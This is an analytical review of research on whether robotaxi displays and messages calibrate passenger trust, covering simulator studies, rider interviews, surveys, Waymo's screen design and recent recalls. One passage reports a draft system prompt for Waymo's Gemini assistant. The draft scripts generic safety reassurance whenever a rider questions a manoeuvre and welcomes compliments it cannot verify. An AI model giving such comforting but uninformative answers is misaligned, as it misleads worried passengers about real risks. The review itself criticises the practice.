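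However, the evidence from the refusals is weak. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests. The reported test statistics imply that the two groups differed by one person on the first drive, and that on the second drive four people refused the unreliable robot and nobody refused the reliable one. The conclusion therefore depends on about four drivers' choices. The full explanations also always came first, so people had heard more errors by the second drive, which could equally explain the refusals.

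Refusing may not have been the right response either. The simulated car reached its limits in the same kinds of events whichever robot was speaking. A driver with well-calibrated trust might have doubted the details the robot gave and still taken the wheel.

Older experiments that varied both explanations and reliability have also produced conflicting results. Taylor and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment in which people used an automated assistant to recognise targets. More information about how the assistant worked led to the best performance when it was reliable and the worst when it was not, a sign of complacency. Kraus et al., however, found that a transparent system could prevent the usual drop in trust after a malfunction.

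That result could mean that the information comforted drivers, so they dismissed a failure that should have worried them. It could also mean that the information had already led them to expect such failures, so they had no reason to lose trust when one occurred. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare how often drivers expected the system to fail with how often it did.

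### Misses and false alarms

Two experiments from 2025 varied how often the car's recognition failed and whether it missed hazards or gave false alarms. In Chen and Liu's *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (2025), 60 drivers each took six 18-minute drives in a simulator. Every drive had 15 events, and the system responded correctly to 93, 80 or 60 per cent of them, making one, three or six errors. The errors were misses (no warning of an obstacle) on half the drives and false alarms (a warning about an empty road) on the other half. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every event.

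Drivers trusted the system less when it was less reliable, and their trust recovered only partly when it started giving correct warnings again. At 80 and 60 per cent reliability, misses lowered trust more than false alarms did. That is sensible, since a miss could cause a crash, while a false alarm is only briefly annoying. Drivers were also 0.41 seconds slower at the next takeover after a miss (*p* = 0.007), but a false alarm made no significant difference.

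These drivers learned about misses because every miss put an obstacle in their path, a lesson that a robotaxi passenger will rarely get.

Chen and Liu also found that drivers took longer to take over without a warning than with one, by 0.65 seconds on average. The difference was 1.57 seconds in the most reliable car when drivers were also searching for a letter on a tablet. Drivers may have been right to trust that car, which made only one error in 15 events, but knowing its average reliability didn't help them recognise the one event where it failed.

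Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, came closer to testing passengers. They covered the steering wheel and pedals of a simulator so that their 30 participants would not feel they were driving. On each of 16 short rides, the car approached a junction in fog, and a screen showed whether the car had detected a moving obstacle and recommended going straight on or braking. The participant had about seven seconds to choose either option by pressing a key. The report and recommendation were right 100 per cent of the time for one group, 75 per cent for another, and 50 per cent for the third.

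People trusted the more reliable systems more, but were less aware of the situation around them. Lower awareness is acceptable when the system is always right. It is more dangerous when the system is right 75 per cent of the time, because one recommendation in four is wrong and the participant has to notice which.

Before each ride, the screen also described the system's reliability in either positive or negative terms. Participants may have based their trust on this description instead of the car's reports, and because every participant saw one, the experiment can't separate the two effects. If the description was responsible, an operator could calibrate trust fairly easily by publishing honest reliability figures.

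Li and colleagues also report higher trust in "false alarm" events than in "miss" events. Each name covers every ride of its type, including those on which the system was right. The junction was empty in "false alarm" events, while a pedestrian was about to cross in "miss" events. The difference in trust may therefore partly reflect how people feel about approaching a pedestrian in fog.

### Passengers who watch real recognition errors

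In the experiments above, researchers decided when the system would be wrong, but Jansen and colleagues used real recognition software and left its errors in. Fifty people in the United States watched eight-minute videos of city traffic in Ulm, Germany, as if they were passengers in a Level 4 or 5 car. Coloured overlays marked vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and traffic signs. Icons above pedestrians showed whether the software predicted they would cross.

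The overlay can reveal objects the vehicle has missed, because a missed pedestrian stays visible but uncoloured. A misclassified object gets the wrong colour only if its true and assigned categories have different colours. A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist would not stand out, because both are red. So a passenger who is watching the road can learn more from the overlay than from a single confidence value.

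Participants watched a morning and an evening ride on each of three days. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose too, from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3. The software was the same throughout, so better recognition can't explain the rise in trust. Participants may have started out too wary and learned that the errors did little harm, or they may have got used to the errors. The experiment had no group without overlays and no worse system for comparison, so it can't show which explanation is right.

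One set of answers suggests overtrust. Participants rated the statement that the car recognises all vehicles perfectly in every situation, from 1 (total disagreement) to 7 (total agreement). The average was 5.68 after morning rides and 5.84 after evening ones. Six short videos could not justify that claim, and no recognition software is that reliable. Some participants complained about inconsistent detection of pedestrians, so people can notice individual errors and still overestimate the whole system.

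The researchers added the overlays after filming, so, as in the experiments with wrong messages, no recognition error could affect the driving.

### From the driver's seat to the back seat

None of these experiments tested passengers in both a capable and a less capable car, with messages on and off in each. The best evidence of calibration comes from Kunze's heartbeat display, which was tested on people who knew they might have to take the wheel. They therefore had a reason to check the display and could use what they learned from it.

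A robotaxi passenger won't spend 12 per cent of her time watching a heartbeat display if she is reading, and she won't see it at all if she is asleep. A vibrating seat would get her attention, but it would interrupt the reading or sleep that made the ride attractive. She also can't take over the driving, so she wouldn't benefit from safer takeovers.

An uncertainty display is also somewhat odd in a Level 4 car, which is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop when it can't continue. If the display shows high uncertainty and the car drives on, the passenger may reasonably wonder why it hasn't stopped. She can't tell from a red light whether the situation is slightly harder than usual but within the car's limits, or something worse.

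Kunze's drivers without a display trusted the car as much in thick fog as in clear air. Passengers would probably make the same mistake unaided, since they have less reason than those drivers to think about the car's limits. Information about those limits would be most useful to passengers before the ride, when they can still wait for the fog to lift or choose another way home. A notice in the booking app would also reach them while they are awake and looking at a screen.

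The passenger would have to put up with many false warnings. Suppose a car mishandles 1 junction in 10,000, and its display gives a warning at 90 per cent of those junctions and at 1 per cent of the rest. Over 10,000 junctions, it will give about 100 false warnings and 0.9 true ones. After a warning, the chance that the car will mishandle the junction rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, so the warning is informative. A driver can respond by glancing at the road, which takes a second. The passenger can usually only worry, and she would do so needlessly about 100 times for every junction the car mishandles.

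How much she would worry is uncertain. Kunze's heartbeat display made drivers work harder, but it did not significantly increase their frustration or heart rates. Omeiza's passengers became more anxious when half of the messages were wrong. An uneasy driver can take control of the car, so Kunze's results may understate the anxiety of a rider who can't.

Some passengers might accept that anxiety. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), blind and low-vision people described trusting strangers with their lives as a normal part of getting around. They still wanted a driverless car to keep them informed, and one wanted to be aware of what was happening "because you're throwing all your trust in it". An uncertainty signal would have to reach them through sound or vibration, and they could not check it by looking at the street.

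To test whether such signals calibrate passengers' trust, researchers could follow *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), which recommends varying the quality of a car's advice separately from the quality of its driving. It also treats people's later choices as stronger evidence than favourable ratings. Researchers should therefore measure whether passengers who have had the signal become less willing to book a ride in fog but stay just as willing on a clear day.

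## What riders of working robotaxis report

Researchers have begun to ride along in working robotaxis and to interview and survey passengers. Unlike people in a simulator, who know that nothing can hit them, these passengers travel through real traffic in cars running real recognition software. The studies record how people use the screen when their safety depends on the vehicle, and which gaps they notice. They do not replace the missing experiment comparing a capable car with a less capable one, because the researchers could not make the cars drive worse on purpose.

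### Thirty first rides in Guangzhou

Wang, Hu and colleagues, in *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (2025), took 30 people aged 18 to 36 on their first robotaxi ride. The car, from the Chinese company Pony.ai, had nobody in the driver's seat and drove about 15 kilometres through Guangzhou in around 40 minutes. Each participant sat in the back, with one researcher alongside and another in front. A screen showed what the car detected and the path it planned. Participants could look at the screen or out of the window but could not use their phones. They said aloud what they were thinking. Every two minutes, they also rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7 and explained any change if they could.

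Trust went up and down for 16 riders, rose over the ride for 11, stayed constant for 2 and fell for 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust generally increased. The 11 rises against 1 fall support that, but the team gives no average ratings, and fluctuation was the commonest pattern. Riders gave these reasons:

| Trust | Riders | Explanations | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 21 | 31 | Smooth, cautious driving; coping with complex traffic; the screen |
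| Fell | 12 | 26 | Puzzling or unsafe manoeuvres; slow responses; existing distrust |
| Stayed the same | 15 | 24 | Predictable driving; simple traffic; a familiar road |

A 40-minute ride allows about 20 ratings, or 600 for the whole group, so these 81 explanations cover roughly one rating in seven. Riders could explain only the changes they noticed, so if a tidy-looking screen gradually made someone more trusting, she might never have mentioned it.

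The fluctuation may be a good sign, since calibrated trust requires riders to distinguish between situations, losing trust after a bad manoeuvre and regaining it after a good one. But they have to judge the manoeuvres correctly. One rider lost trust when the car cut across a bus's path at a junction, which sounds like a real planning error. Another lost trust over a lane change that seemed incomprehensible but may have been sensible, since someone in the back seat can easily miss the reason for it. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on the riders' own accounts, so they can't tell whether trust rose and fell at the right moments. A driving instructor could have judged the manoeuvres independently from recordings of the same rides.

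### Motorcycles, tricycles and traffic cones

Sixteen of the riders made 36 comments about the screen, and more than half of the comments were negative. The clearest positive one came from a rider who trusted the car more after the screen displayed a small motorcycle in traffic. The display was good evidence that the car had detected that motorcycle, but one detection isn't enough to support the rider's broader conclusion that the car was "very good at recognizing information on the road".

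The same rider and two others pointed out that the screen drew bicycles and tricycles identically, although they differ a good deal in size. This rider and one other also said the display was slow to update. The rider evidently noticed these faults and gained trust during the same ride.

Identical icons for bicycles and tricycles could mean that the perception system confuses the two, or that a designer drew one icon for both. Confusion would matter if the planner then left too little room for the tricycle, which is wider. The delays are just as ambiguous, because the car may have detected an object well before the screen displayed it. The riders found real faults in the display, but they could not tell whether the driving software had the same faults.

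None of the comments Wang and colleagues quote describes a road user missing from the screen altogether. The car may have detected everyone, or riders may not have noticed an omission, since they would have had to compare a busy street with a busy screen for 40 minutes.

Some riders found the display hard to interpret at first but got used to it during the ride. The rider who had praised the motorcycle display looked back at the screen when traffic grew complicated and began to feel worrying. If other riders do the same, they check the screen most when the car is most likely to make a mistake, which is also when a lagging or incomplete display would do the most harm.

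American riders also seem to infer a lot from what the screen shows, at least by the operator's account. An Institute of Design article about its graduate Ryan Powell, head of user experience at the robotaxi company Waymo, describes drawings of traffic cones as surprisingly effective in construction zones, where passengers often felt anxious. Powell says people are impressed that the car "actually understands" how the cones are arranged. Cones drawn in the right places show that the car detected them, but "understands" suggests that it can also respond to them correctly. A car can detect a hazard and still fail to respond, as the test car did when its planner ignored a correctly detected cyclist.

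A woman in Chongqing who had taken 67 robotaxi rides gained trust from a red icon on the car's map. She told Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, that when she zoomed in, the icon appeared where the road was under construction. Deng and He treat the icon as a feature that helps riders feel that the car can detect its surroundings. But such an icon may come from a database of roadworks, in which case it would appear even if the sensors had detected nothing.

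### Rides with the screen covered

Wang and colleagues had no comparison group without a screen. Xie, Wang and He (2025) included a comparison in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort* (HMI stands for human–machine interface). Sixteen people aged 18 to 32, all new to autonomous vehicles, each took two rides of about half an hour in a commercial driverless robotaxi, at least three days apart. On one ride, a cover hid the part of the screen that showed detected objects and the planned path. Half the participants had the covered screen first.

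Trust rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale over the first ride (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.88). About two-thirds of that gain remained when people returned days later, and the second ride did not raise trust significantly further. Covering the screen made no significant difference to trust (*p* = 0.3).

Participants also rated whether they could form a mental model of the car and forecast its behaviour, which the researchers call perceived transparency. These ratings rose by 1.46 points after a ride, a large change, but again the cover made no significant difference (*p* = 0.6). Riding in the car was enough to make people feel that they could predict it, but the researchers did not test whether they could.

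The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of messages. It was also a study of motion sickness, so every participant was prone to it, and everyone watched documentaries throughout the ride. Their pay depended on a quiz about the films, and a researcher reminded them to watch if they looked away. The planned path appeared only at the edge of the screen. With 16 people, the study could reliably detect only large effects. All the rides also went smoothly, so participants never needed an explanation for an alarming manoeuvre.

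Wang's riders talked aloud about trust with two researchers in the car and had little to look at except the road and the screen. Xie's riders were paid to watch a film, which is closer to how many people will use a robotaxi. The effect of the same kind of display on an ordinary passenger probably lies somewhere between its effects on these two groups.

### Driving style as a source of trust

All 30 of Wang's riders commented on the driving, making 143 comments in total, about four times as many as they made about the screen. When their trust rose, they most often credited cautious, smooth driving, such as keeping a safe distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Together with the small difference the cover made, these comments suggest that first-time riders base their trust mainly on how the car moves.

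The comment counts somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the car drives the whole time while a rider may glance at the screen only now and then. Many of the falls in trust involved manoeuvres that riders could not explain, and a message giving the reason might have changed how riders judged those manoeuvres. The displays in both studies showed objects and a path but no reasons, which Xie and colleagues suggest as one explanation for their result. A reason for the puzzling lane change would have prevented an undeserved loss of trust if the manoeuvre was sound, but if it was a mistake, a plausible reason would have made the mistake harder to notice.

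Riders have good reason to consider how the car drives, since their safety depends on it. Fifteen of Wang's participants commented on the car's conservative style, and most of them liked it. Slow speeds and wide gaps leave more time to react, but a car may also leave wide gaps because it is bad at predicting what others will do. One rider in Guangzhou observed that a conservative style is not necessarily a safe one.

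The woman with 67 rides told Deng and He that a human driver can sense whether a pedestrian wants to cross, but the robotaxi seems to register only that someone is there. She may be wrong about the software, but she was distinguishing detection from prediction, and a screen showing correctly labelled pedestrians would not have helped her do that.

Eleven of Wang's riders described 14 cases of abrupt braking, steering or lane changes, often near large lorries or vehicles spraying water. Some were startled, but two said they expected such manoeuvres from a robotaxi and that their trust was unaffected. Their experiences were much like the others', so the difference probably came from what they believed before the ride.

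### Messages that left riders confused

Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi users aged 19 to 29, whose experience ranged from one ride to more than 100. Sixteen had used Apollo Go. The researchers also took 22 rides with several operators between October 2025 and January 2026 and kept diaries.

The woman who had taken 67 rides noticed that the car sometimes said something like "the traffic situation is a bit complex", apparently always in the same words. The phrase is close to a placebic explanation. A first-time rider might take it as a description of the traffic, but she had heard it often enough to find it uninformative. Any trust that such a phrase creates may therefore fade with use, which a study of first-time riders could not detect.

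A specific and accurate message can be just as unhelpful. A 20-year-old man described a turn where his robotaxi met another coming the other way. Both stopped, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes, while his screen kept showing a car ahead. The detection was correct, but the cars failed to get past each other, presumably because each was waiting for the other to go. He guessed that the other car was displaying the same message but could not confirm this. After the first minute, he needed to know whether the car had a plan for getting out and whether anyone at the company knew it was stuck.

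On her second ride, a woman in Shanghai saw the words "sensor lost" on the dashboard. She did not know what they meant, and said that a more nervous person could have found them quite scary. Of all the notices that riders described in these studies, only this one reported a fault in the perception system itself, so it could have been the most useful for calibrating trust. But it did not indicate whether the car could still drive safely with its other sensors, so she had no way to decide whether to finish the ride or ask for a stop.

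At other times, riders got no message when they most wanted one. A woman who had taken at least 20 rides said the car gave no spoken or written explanation when it braked hard. Most of Deng and He's interviewees wanted explanations mainly for unusual events, such as an accident, an emergency stop or a long wait. At least one also wanted the car to announce routine lane changes and acceleration, as a navigation app announces turns.

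During one of the researchers' own rides, the car began to drive abnormally slowly. The researcher panicked and wanted to get out, but could not see an emergency button. The researcher eventually reached customer service through a phone icon on the screen, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Neither customer service nor the remote driver explained what had happened. The researcher therefore could not tell whether the car had malfunctioned or had responded cautiously to something the researcher had not noticed, and had no better idea of what to do the next time a robotaxi slowed down.

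Almost none of Basantis's riders pressed the stop button. The researcher, by contrast, had time to become alarmed and look for help, but still had to find the control. Deng and He later found an SOS button above the front passenger seat in Pony.ai cars, but nothing inside the cars explained it.

### Riders who want comfort as well as facts

Several riders wanted messages to soothe them. One woman asked for explanations to include some reassurance and "not be so cold". Even a man who had taken more than 100 rides said that offering comfort would show a more human-centred design.

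Another woman said that being alone in a closed space can be frightening. She wanted the car to tell her what was happening ahead, why it was responding as it did and how many minutes she would have to wait. This would give her a sense of control and make her feel better. She could check much of this information by looking out of the window or at a clock. For her, at least, a good reason message would also be comforting.

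An operator could calm a rider and still leave her able to notice a problem. After a hard stop, a message such as "A scooter cut in front of us, and the lane is clear again" can calm her, and she can see for herself whether the lane is clear. "Don't worry, you are safe" may calm her equally well, but it gives her nothing to check.

Deng and He recommend combining reasons for the car's actions with emotional reassurance, and letting passengers adjust the balance. This suits different tastes, but a rider who chose only reassurance would lose the facts that could warn her. Deng and He do say that everyone should get essential information, such as an explanation during an emergency.

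Emotional messages may not increase trust. Deng and He cite a survey by Liu et al. in which trust in imagined robotaxis was highest in the scenarios with the least emotional engagement. They also describe a field study by Gu et al. in which detailed text explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. That is good if the incidents were harmless, but if some were dangerous, it would mean the text had kept passengers from noticing the danger.

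### Surveys of riders

Surveys reach more people but provide less detail about any particular message. J.D. Power (2024), a market-research company, found that 76 per cent of Americans who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident about riding in a fully automated vehicle, compared with 34 per cent of non-riders in cities with robotaxis and 20 per cent of the general population. According to Automotive Dive, the company surveyed 733 riders and non-riders in five cities and a national sample of 3,000.

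Riding can't explain the whole gap between 76 and 20 per cent, because people who distrust robotaxis mostly don't ride in them. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning the same people before and after a ride, and found a moderate rise in trust.

Surveys taken after a ride can also miss changes in trust during it. In an earlier survey, J.D. Power (2023) found that 47 per cent of riders had gained trust during a ride. CBT News, in *New J.D. Power study reveals most consumers still uneasy about robotaxis*, reports that another 51 per cent had kept a high level of trust, which leaves about 2 per cent for every other outcome. Yet 12 of Wang's 30 riders explained at least one fall in trust as it happened. The cars and countries differed, and J.D. Power described its riders as early adopters of technology, but people may also forget a brief loss of trust after arriving safely.

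Riders can be satisfied and still have doubts. The Americans in the 2024 survey rated the experience 8.53 out of 10. In Counterpoint Research's *Survey* (2025) of the United States and China, people who had used robotaxis named safety as the main thing to improve. Americans cited a lack of trust in the technology, while Chinese respondents cited anxiety about the ride or about not being in control.

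Some academic surveys link trust to transparency. According to Deng and He's summary, Liu et al. found that transparency, a sense of control, the brand's reputation and comfort in the cabin shaped riders' trust and sense of safety. Riders gave more weight to control and brand at night, and to comfort by day. Yuan also associates higher perceived transparency with lower anxiety and greater comfort in the Apollo Go simulation.

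These links are weak evidence about hazard messages, because a car can seem transparent for other reasons. Xie's participants rated the car as far more predictable after a ride, whether or not they could see the display. Relaxed passengers may also rate the car higher on everything, including transparency. Cai and Wang (2025) surveyed 336 people who had used Apollo's robotaxis in Wuhan, but their model combines trust and support for government policy into one factor, so it doesn't isolate what riders think of the car.

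*Who moves with the robotaxi*, a computer analysis of how people in different roles discuss robotaxis, found that passengers expressed trust and described good rides, while pedestrians focused on safety, accountability and whether they could tell what the car was about to do. A pedestrian knows at once if a robotaxi brakes uncomfortably late for her, but a passenger may be reading and not notice.

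### Trust after many uneventful rides

The man with more than 100 rides had worried at first that the car might lose its signal or run out of power. Neither happened, and he gradually relaxed. His experience justifies some of his growing confidence, but by the rule of three, 100 rides without a given problem exclude only rates above about 3 per cent of rides.

Other riders relied on evidence from outside the car. One trusted the car because she had heard of no accidents, another because the authorities allowed it to operate, and a third because operators had introduced the service city by city. Such evidence draws on far more rides than any passenger will take, but its reliability depends on the quality of the reporting and regulation.

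Several of the people whom Deng and He interviewed also trusted the cars more in some conditions than in others. One woman trusted them more in sunshine because rain would affect the cameras and sensors. A man worried about fog, and the woman with 67 rides worried about darkness. Kunze's drivers who had no uncertainty display did not make this kind of distinction. However, Deng and He's interviewers asked directly when trust grew or shrank, which would prompt people to think about weather. Nobody checked whether these riders avoided robotaxis in the rain. None of the riders attributed the distinction to a message from the car.

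The man whose robotaxi had blocked another said he would not take a robotaxi in heavy traffic because it might get stuck. He seems to have learned something fairly specific from the failure. The lesson came from the long wait, since the message on the screen had been correct throughout.

Riders can also generalise too far from a good experience. After two rides, the woman in Shanghai found the service reassuringly strict because the car would not start until she had fastened her seat belt. But on one of the researchers' own rides, a robotaxi set off while the passenger's belt was undone. Another rider believed the cabin camera was only for calls and recorded nothing, which Deng and He identified as a misunderstanding. They could compare these beliefs with what the cars did, but to judge whether a rider was right to trust a robotaxi to detect pedestrians at night, they would have needed the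 operator's records of how often detection failed.

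## What operators show and say, and what they leave out

An operator knows far more about its cars' failures than any rider can learn, and it designs the screen displays and voice messages that riders get. Waymo says it provides more than a million driverless rides a month in the United States, and it has published a good deal about how it chose what to show riders. Readers can compare those choices with regulators' records of what its cars did wrong.

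### How Waymo draws the street

In Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*, an interview from the first months of Waymo's paid service, Ryan Powell explained what riders see on the passenger screen:

| Object | How the screen shows it |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Moving figures made of laser points, underlined in white |
| Cyclists | Moving figures made of laser points, underlined in blue |
| Other vehicles | Flat blue boxes |
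| Traffic cones | Realistic drawings |
| Buildings | Dimmed shapes |
| The car's planned path | A green line |

The two underline colours let a rider who knows the code spot one kind of misclassification. If the software mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, the line is white instead of blue. The overlays in Jansen's experiment hid that error because they coloured both cyclists and pedestrians red.

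Waymo's designers first drew nearby vehicles from laser points too. Lidar measures only the sides that face it, so the vehicles looked half finished. The team worried that riders would doubt how well the car perceived its surroundings, so they switched to boxes. That doubt would have been mostly mistaken, because every lidar has this limit and the software has to estimate the hidden sides anyway. But the original drawings would have shown riders whether the car had measured a vehicle from hundreds of points or estimated its shape from a few, while a box can look equally solid either way.

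Waymo (2024) invites riders to follow "what the Waymo Driver sees", its name for the driving system. A rider who takes this literally may assume that the screen shows everything the car has detected. In an earlier post on its design principles, Waymo (2019) more accurately called the screen a "simplified view" of what the sensors pick up. Fortune (2017) described an even earlier display that emphasised pedestrians and cyclists and showed trees and buildings only about every five seconds.

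### Which events get a reason

Text on the same screen gives reasons for what the car does. If the car stops for longer than usual, the rider may read "yielding to pedestrians" and see where the pedestrians are. According to Powell, the text also covers traffic signals, stop signs, railway crossings, speed limits and school zones. Waymo adds a sound only when it wants the rider's attention, for instance when the car brakes suddenly for something the rider can't see.

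One of Waymo's alerts differs from nearly every other hazard message in this field because the passenger can act on it at once. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, describes an on-screen and audible warning if a passenger opens her door while a cyclist or scooter is approaching. She can respond by keeping the door shut. But after many correct warnings she may stop looking over her shoulder, and then someone could be injured if the system fails to warn her. Waymo does advise riders to check for themselves before opening the door.

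In Seoul, Kakao Mobility's cars show pedestrians, vehicles and the planned path. Asia Business Daily's *Rainy Night Visibility No Challenge... Kakao's Driverless Taxi Lights Up Gangnam Nights* adds that the monitor shows the car's speed and whether it is driving itself. On the ride fnnews reported, a voice announced the arrival, but neither reporter describes a voice announcing pedestrians or illegally parked cars. A Kakao manager in the front seat explained why the car sometimes brakes sharply.

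Passengers may learn more about the car's limits from the indicator of who is driving than from the icons. The safety driver took over in some complex places, such as school zones and certain junctions, so the indicator can show passengers where the operator prefers a human, although the reason may be legal caution rather than a known weakness. Passengers in a driverless service can't learn this way because there is no safety driver to take over.

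### An assistant with no view of the driving

In July 2026, Waymo announced that riders in its new Ojai cars would be able to talk to Gemini, Google's AI model. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) confirmed Gemini's arrival in August. After pressing an icon, a rider can ask Gemini to change the temperature, find a coffee shop or tell her about a monument.

Gemini, the assistant in Waymo's cars, cannot tell a rider why the car has just braked. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) states that Gemini works independently of the driving system and "does not have access to real-time driving data". It can pass on a spoken request to pull over, but otherwise has no control over the car's movement or route.

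An earlier draft of the assistant's instructions shows how Waymo considered handling questions about the driving. Jane Manchun Wong found the draft, which runs to more than 1,200 lines, in the code of Waymo's app before the assistant's release. *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt* reports that a Waymo spokesperson said such features "may or may not come to our rider experience". The released assistant differs in at least one respect, since the draft version could not request a stop and sent riders to a button on the screen. The draft is therefore not evidence of what riders hear today.

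If a rider questioned or criticised something the car had just done, the draft barred the assistant from explaining, confirming or denying it. The assistant was to move on at once to a general statement, such as "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority." If a nervous rider said that something seemed close, the assistant was to acknowledge the feeling and then assure the rider that the system sees all around the car and keeps a safe distance "from everything it sees".

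This is generic reassurance, since the rider would hear the same thing whether the car had passed a cyclist with two metres to spare or twenty centimetres. Read strictly, the sentence also doesn't cover anything the car has missed, but few nervous passengers will read it that way.

The assistant was to decline to discuss a complaint about a hard stop but welcome a compliment. If a rider admired the smooth ride, it would reply that this was wonderful and that the system was designed for a smooth and safe journey, even though it had no more information about a smooth stretch than about a hard stop.

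Refusing to explain was the right choice for an assistant without driving data. It would have had to invent any specific reason, and a fluent invention could have hidden a real fault. The draft also barred the assistant from making up missing information and from claiming that it was driving or could see the road. That last rule might keep some riders from assuming the car has the assistant's abilities.

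Waymo could have left out the reassurance. The draft already had the assistant point riders to the screen and the support button for other problems. The assistant could have told the nervous rider that it couldn't judge the distance, that the screen showed what the car had detected, and that support staff could help. Waymo says its support agents see live trip information and typically answer calls within 60 seconds.

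The released assistant's effect on trust can only be inferred. A voice that answers well about coffee and monuments may make the whole car seem competent, much as viewers in the Michigan experiment thought a car more reliable when its voice matched their own gender. The draft listed "providing a feeling of security" among the assistant's highest priorities. A friendly answer could also satisfy a rider who would otherwise have looked at the road or called support.

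### What a message would have told riders during known failures

Regulators' records describe several recent failures in enough detail to show, at least roughly, which stage of the driving went wrong. The accounts below of what a passenger would have learned from a hazard message are all inferences, and the cars in Austin and in the flood were empty.

In the first case, the cars recognised a school bus and still drove past it. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, some cars stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off while the lights were still on. A software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The prediction software wrongly classed the car as blocking the bus, and the planner then wrongly moved it out of the way. Waymo knew of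 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes what such an error can look like. In Atlanta, a car stopped beside a school bus, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side. The agency does not say whether the same software fault was responsible.

A rider in one of the recalled cars would probably have read that the car was stopping for a school bus and seen the bus on the screen. The message and the display would both have been correct, giving her good reason to trust the car just before it broke the law. An accurate explanation of why the car then moved would have been more useful. A message such as "Moving to let the school bus through" would have revealed the mistake to anyone who could see that the bus was waiting for children, though another rider might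 have found the move considerate.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", according to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

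A person made the final mistake, so the usual division into perception, prediction and planning doesn't cover it. If a passenger had been on board, the car's question would have been the most valuable message available. It showed doubt about the fact that mattered, which she could have checked through the window. An operator might reasonably refuse to let a passenger's answer control the car, but it could let her warn the remote worker.

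The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known school-bus incidents came after the November fix. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. A rider who heard about the recall and assumed Waymo had solved the problem would have trusted the cars too much around school buses.

Flooding offers a simpler example of a planning failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that an empty car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. A message saying "Slowing for water on the road" would have been accurate and would have comforted many riders. A more alert passenger could have looked at the water and asked to pull over, but the car looks for a safe place before it stops, so the message would have helped only if it came early.

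Both recognition and planning may fail at roadworks. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. A car can't announce a closure it hasn't recognised, so the screen would probably have shown riders an ordinary ramp and no warning.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars around San Francisco drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The screens may well have shown every cone in the right place. Waymo draws cones realistically to reassure riders that the car has detected them, so the display could have reassured a rider even as the car drove into the closed lanes.

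The problem continued after that recall, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. The state found that three of the cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

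The public record is less specific about emergency scenes. In a letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) complained that driverless cars had failed "to recognize and respond to" flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. That wording covers two kinds of failure. A car that didn't recognise the flares would have given no warning, while one that recognised them and drove on could have reported them correctly.

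Some hazards appear too suddenly for a car to tell riders about them before it brakes. In January 2026, a child ran into the road from among stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo going 17 mph braked but hit her. The NTSB reports minor injuries. At that speed a car covers about 7.6 metres every second, so a notice that it had detected her would have come during the braking or after it. A car could instead tell riders beforehand that stopped vehicles are blocking its view, which it could do without detecting the child.

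### Passengers who sleep

All of this assumes the passenger is awake. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home late from a birthday party in Los Angeles. He remembers soft music, then firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right.

The reports don't show how often riders fall asleep in autonomous vehicles, and people fall asleep in ordinary taxis too. A sleeping rider may trust the car completely or may just be tired, but either way she is relying on it without receiving any of its messages.

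Waymo already designs for inattentive riders. In its 2019 post, it expected riders to be texting or resting their eyes, and the Ojai has a Calm Mode that dims the screen and shows very little trip information. A passenger can reasonably want that after a long day, but she would then have to base her trust on what she learned before the ride or on how the car moves.

### What operators have to tell riders

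California requires operators of driverless passenger services to have a Passenger Safety Plan, and to file an update when a change to the service would materially affect the plan. Waymo's plan covers rider education, including a notice at sign-up that the service is driverless and a safety video on the first ride. According to the plan, on-screen notifications during the ride include the arrival time, destination details and instructions if something interrupts the trip. The plan does not commit Waymo to telling riders how often its cars miss or misclassify objects, or in which conditions they do worse.

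Recall notices don't fill this gap, because they normally go to the owners of the affected vehicles, and Waymo owns all of its own. In each of its three filings on school buses, flooding and construction zones, Waymo planned no owner notification and stated that the rules required none. The filings are public, but a rider has to look for them.

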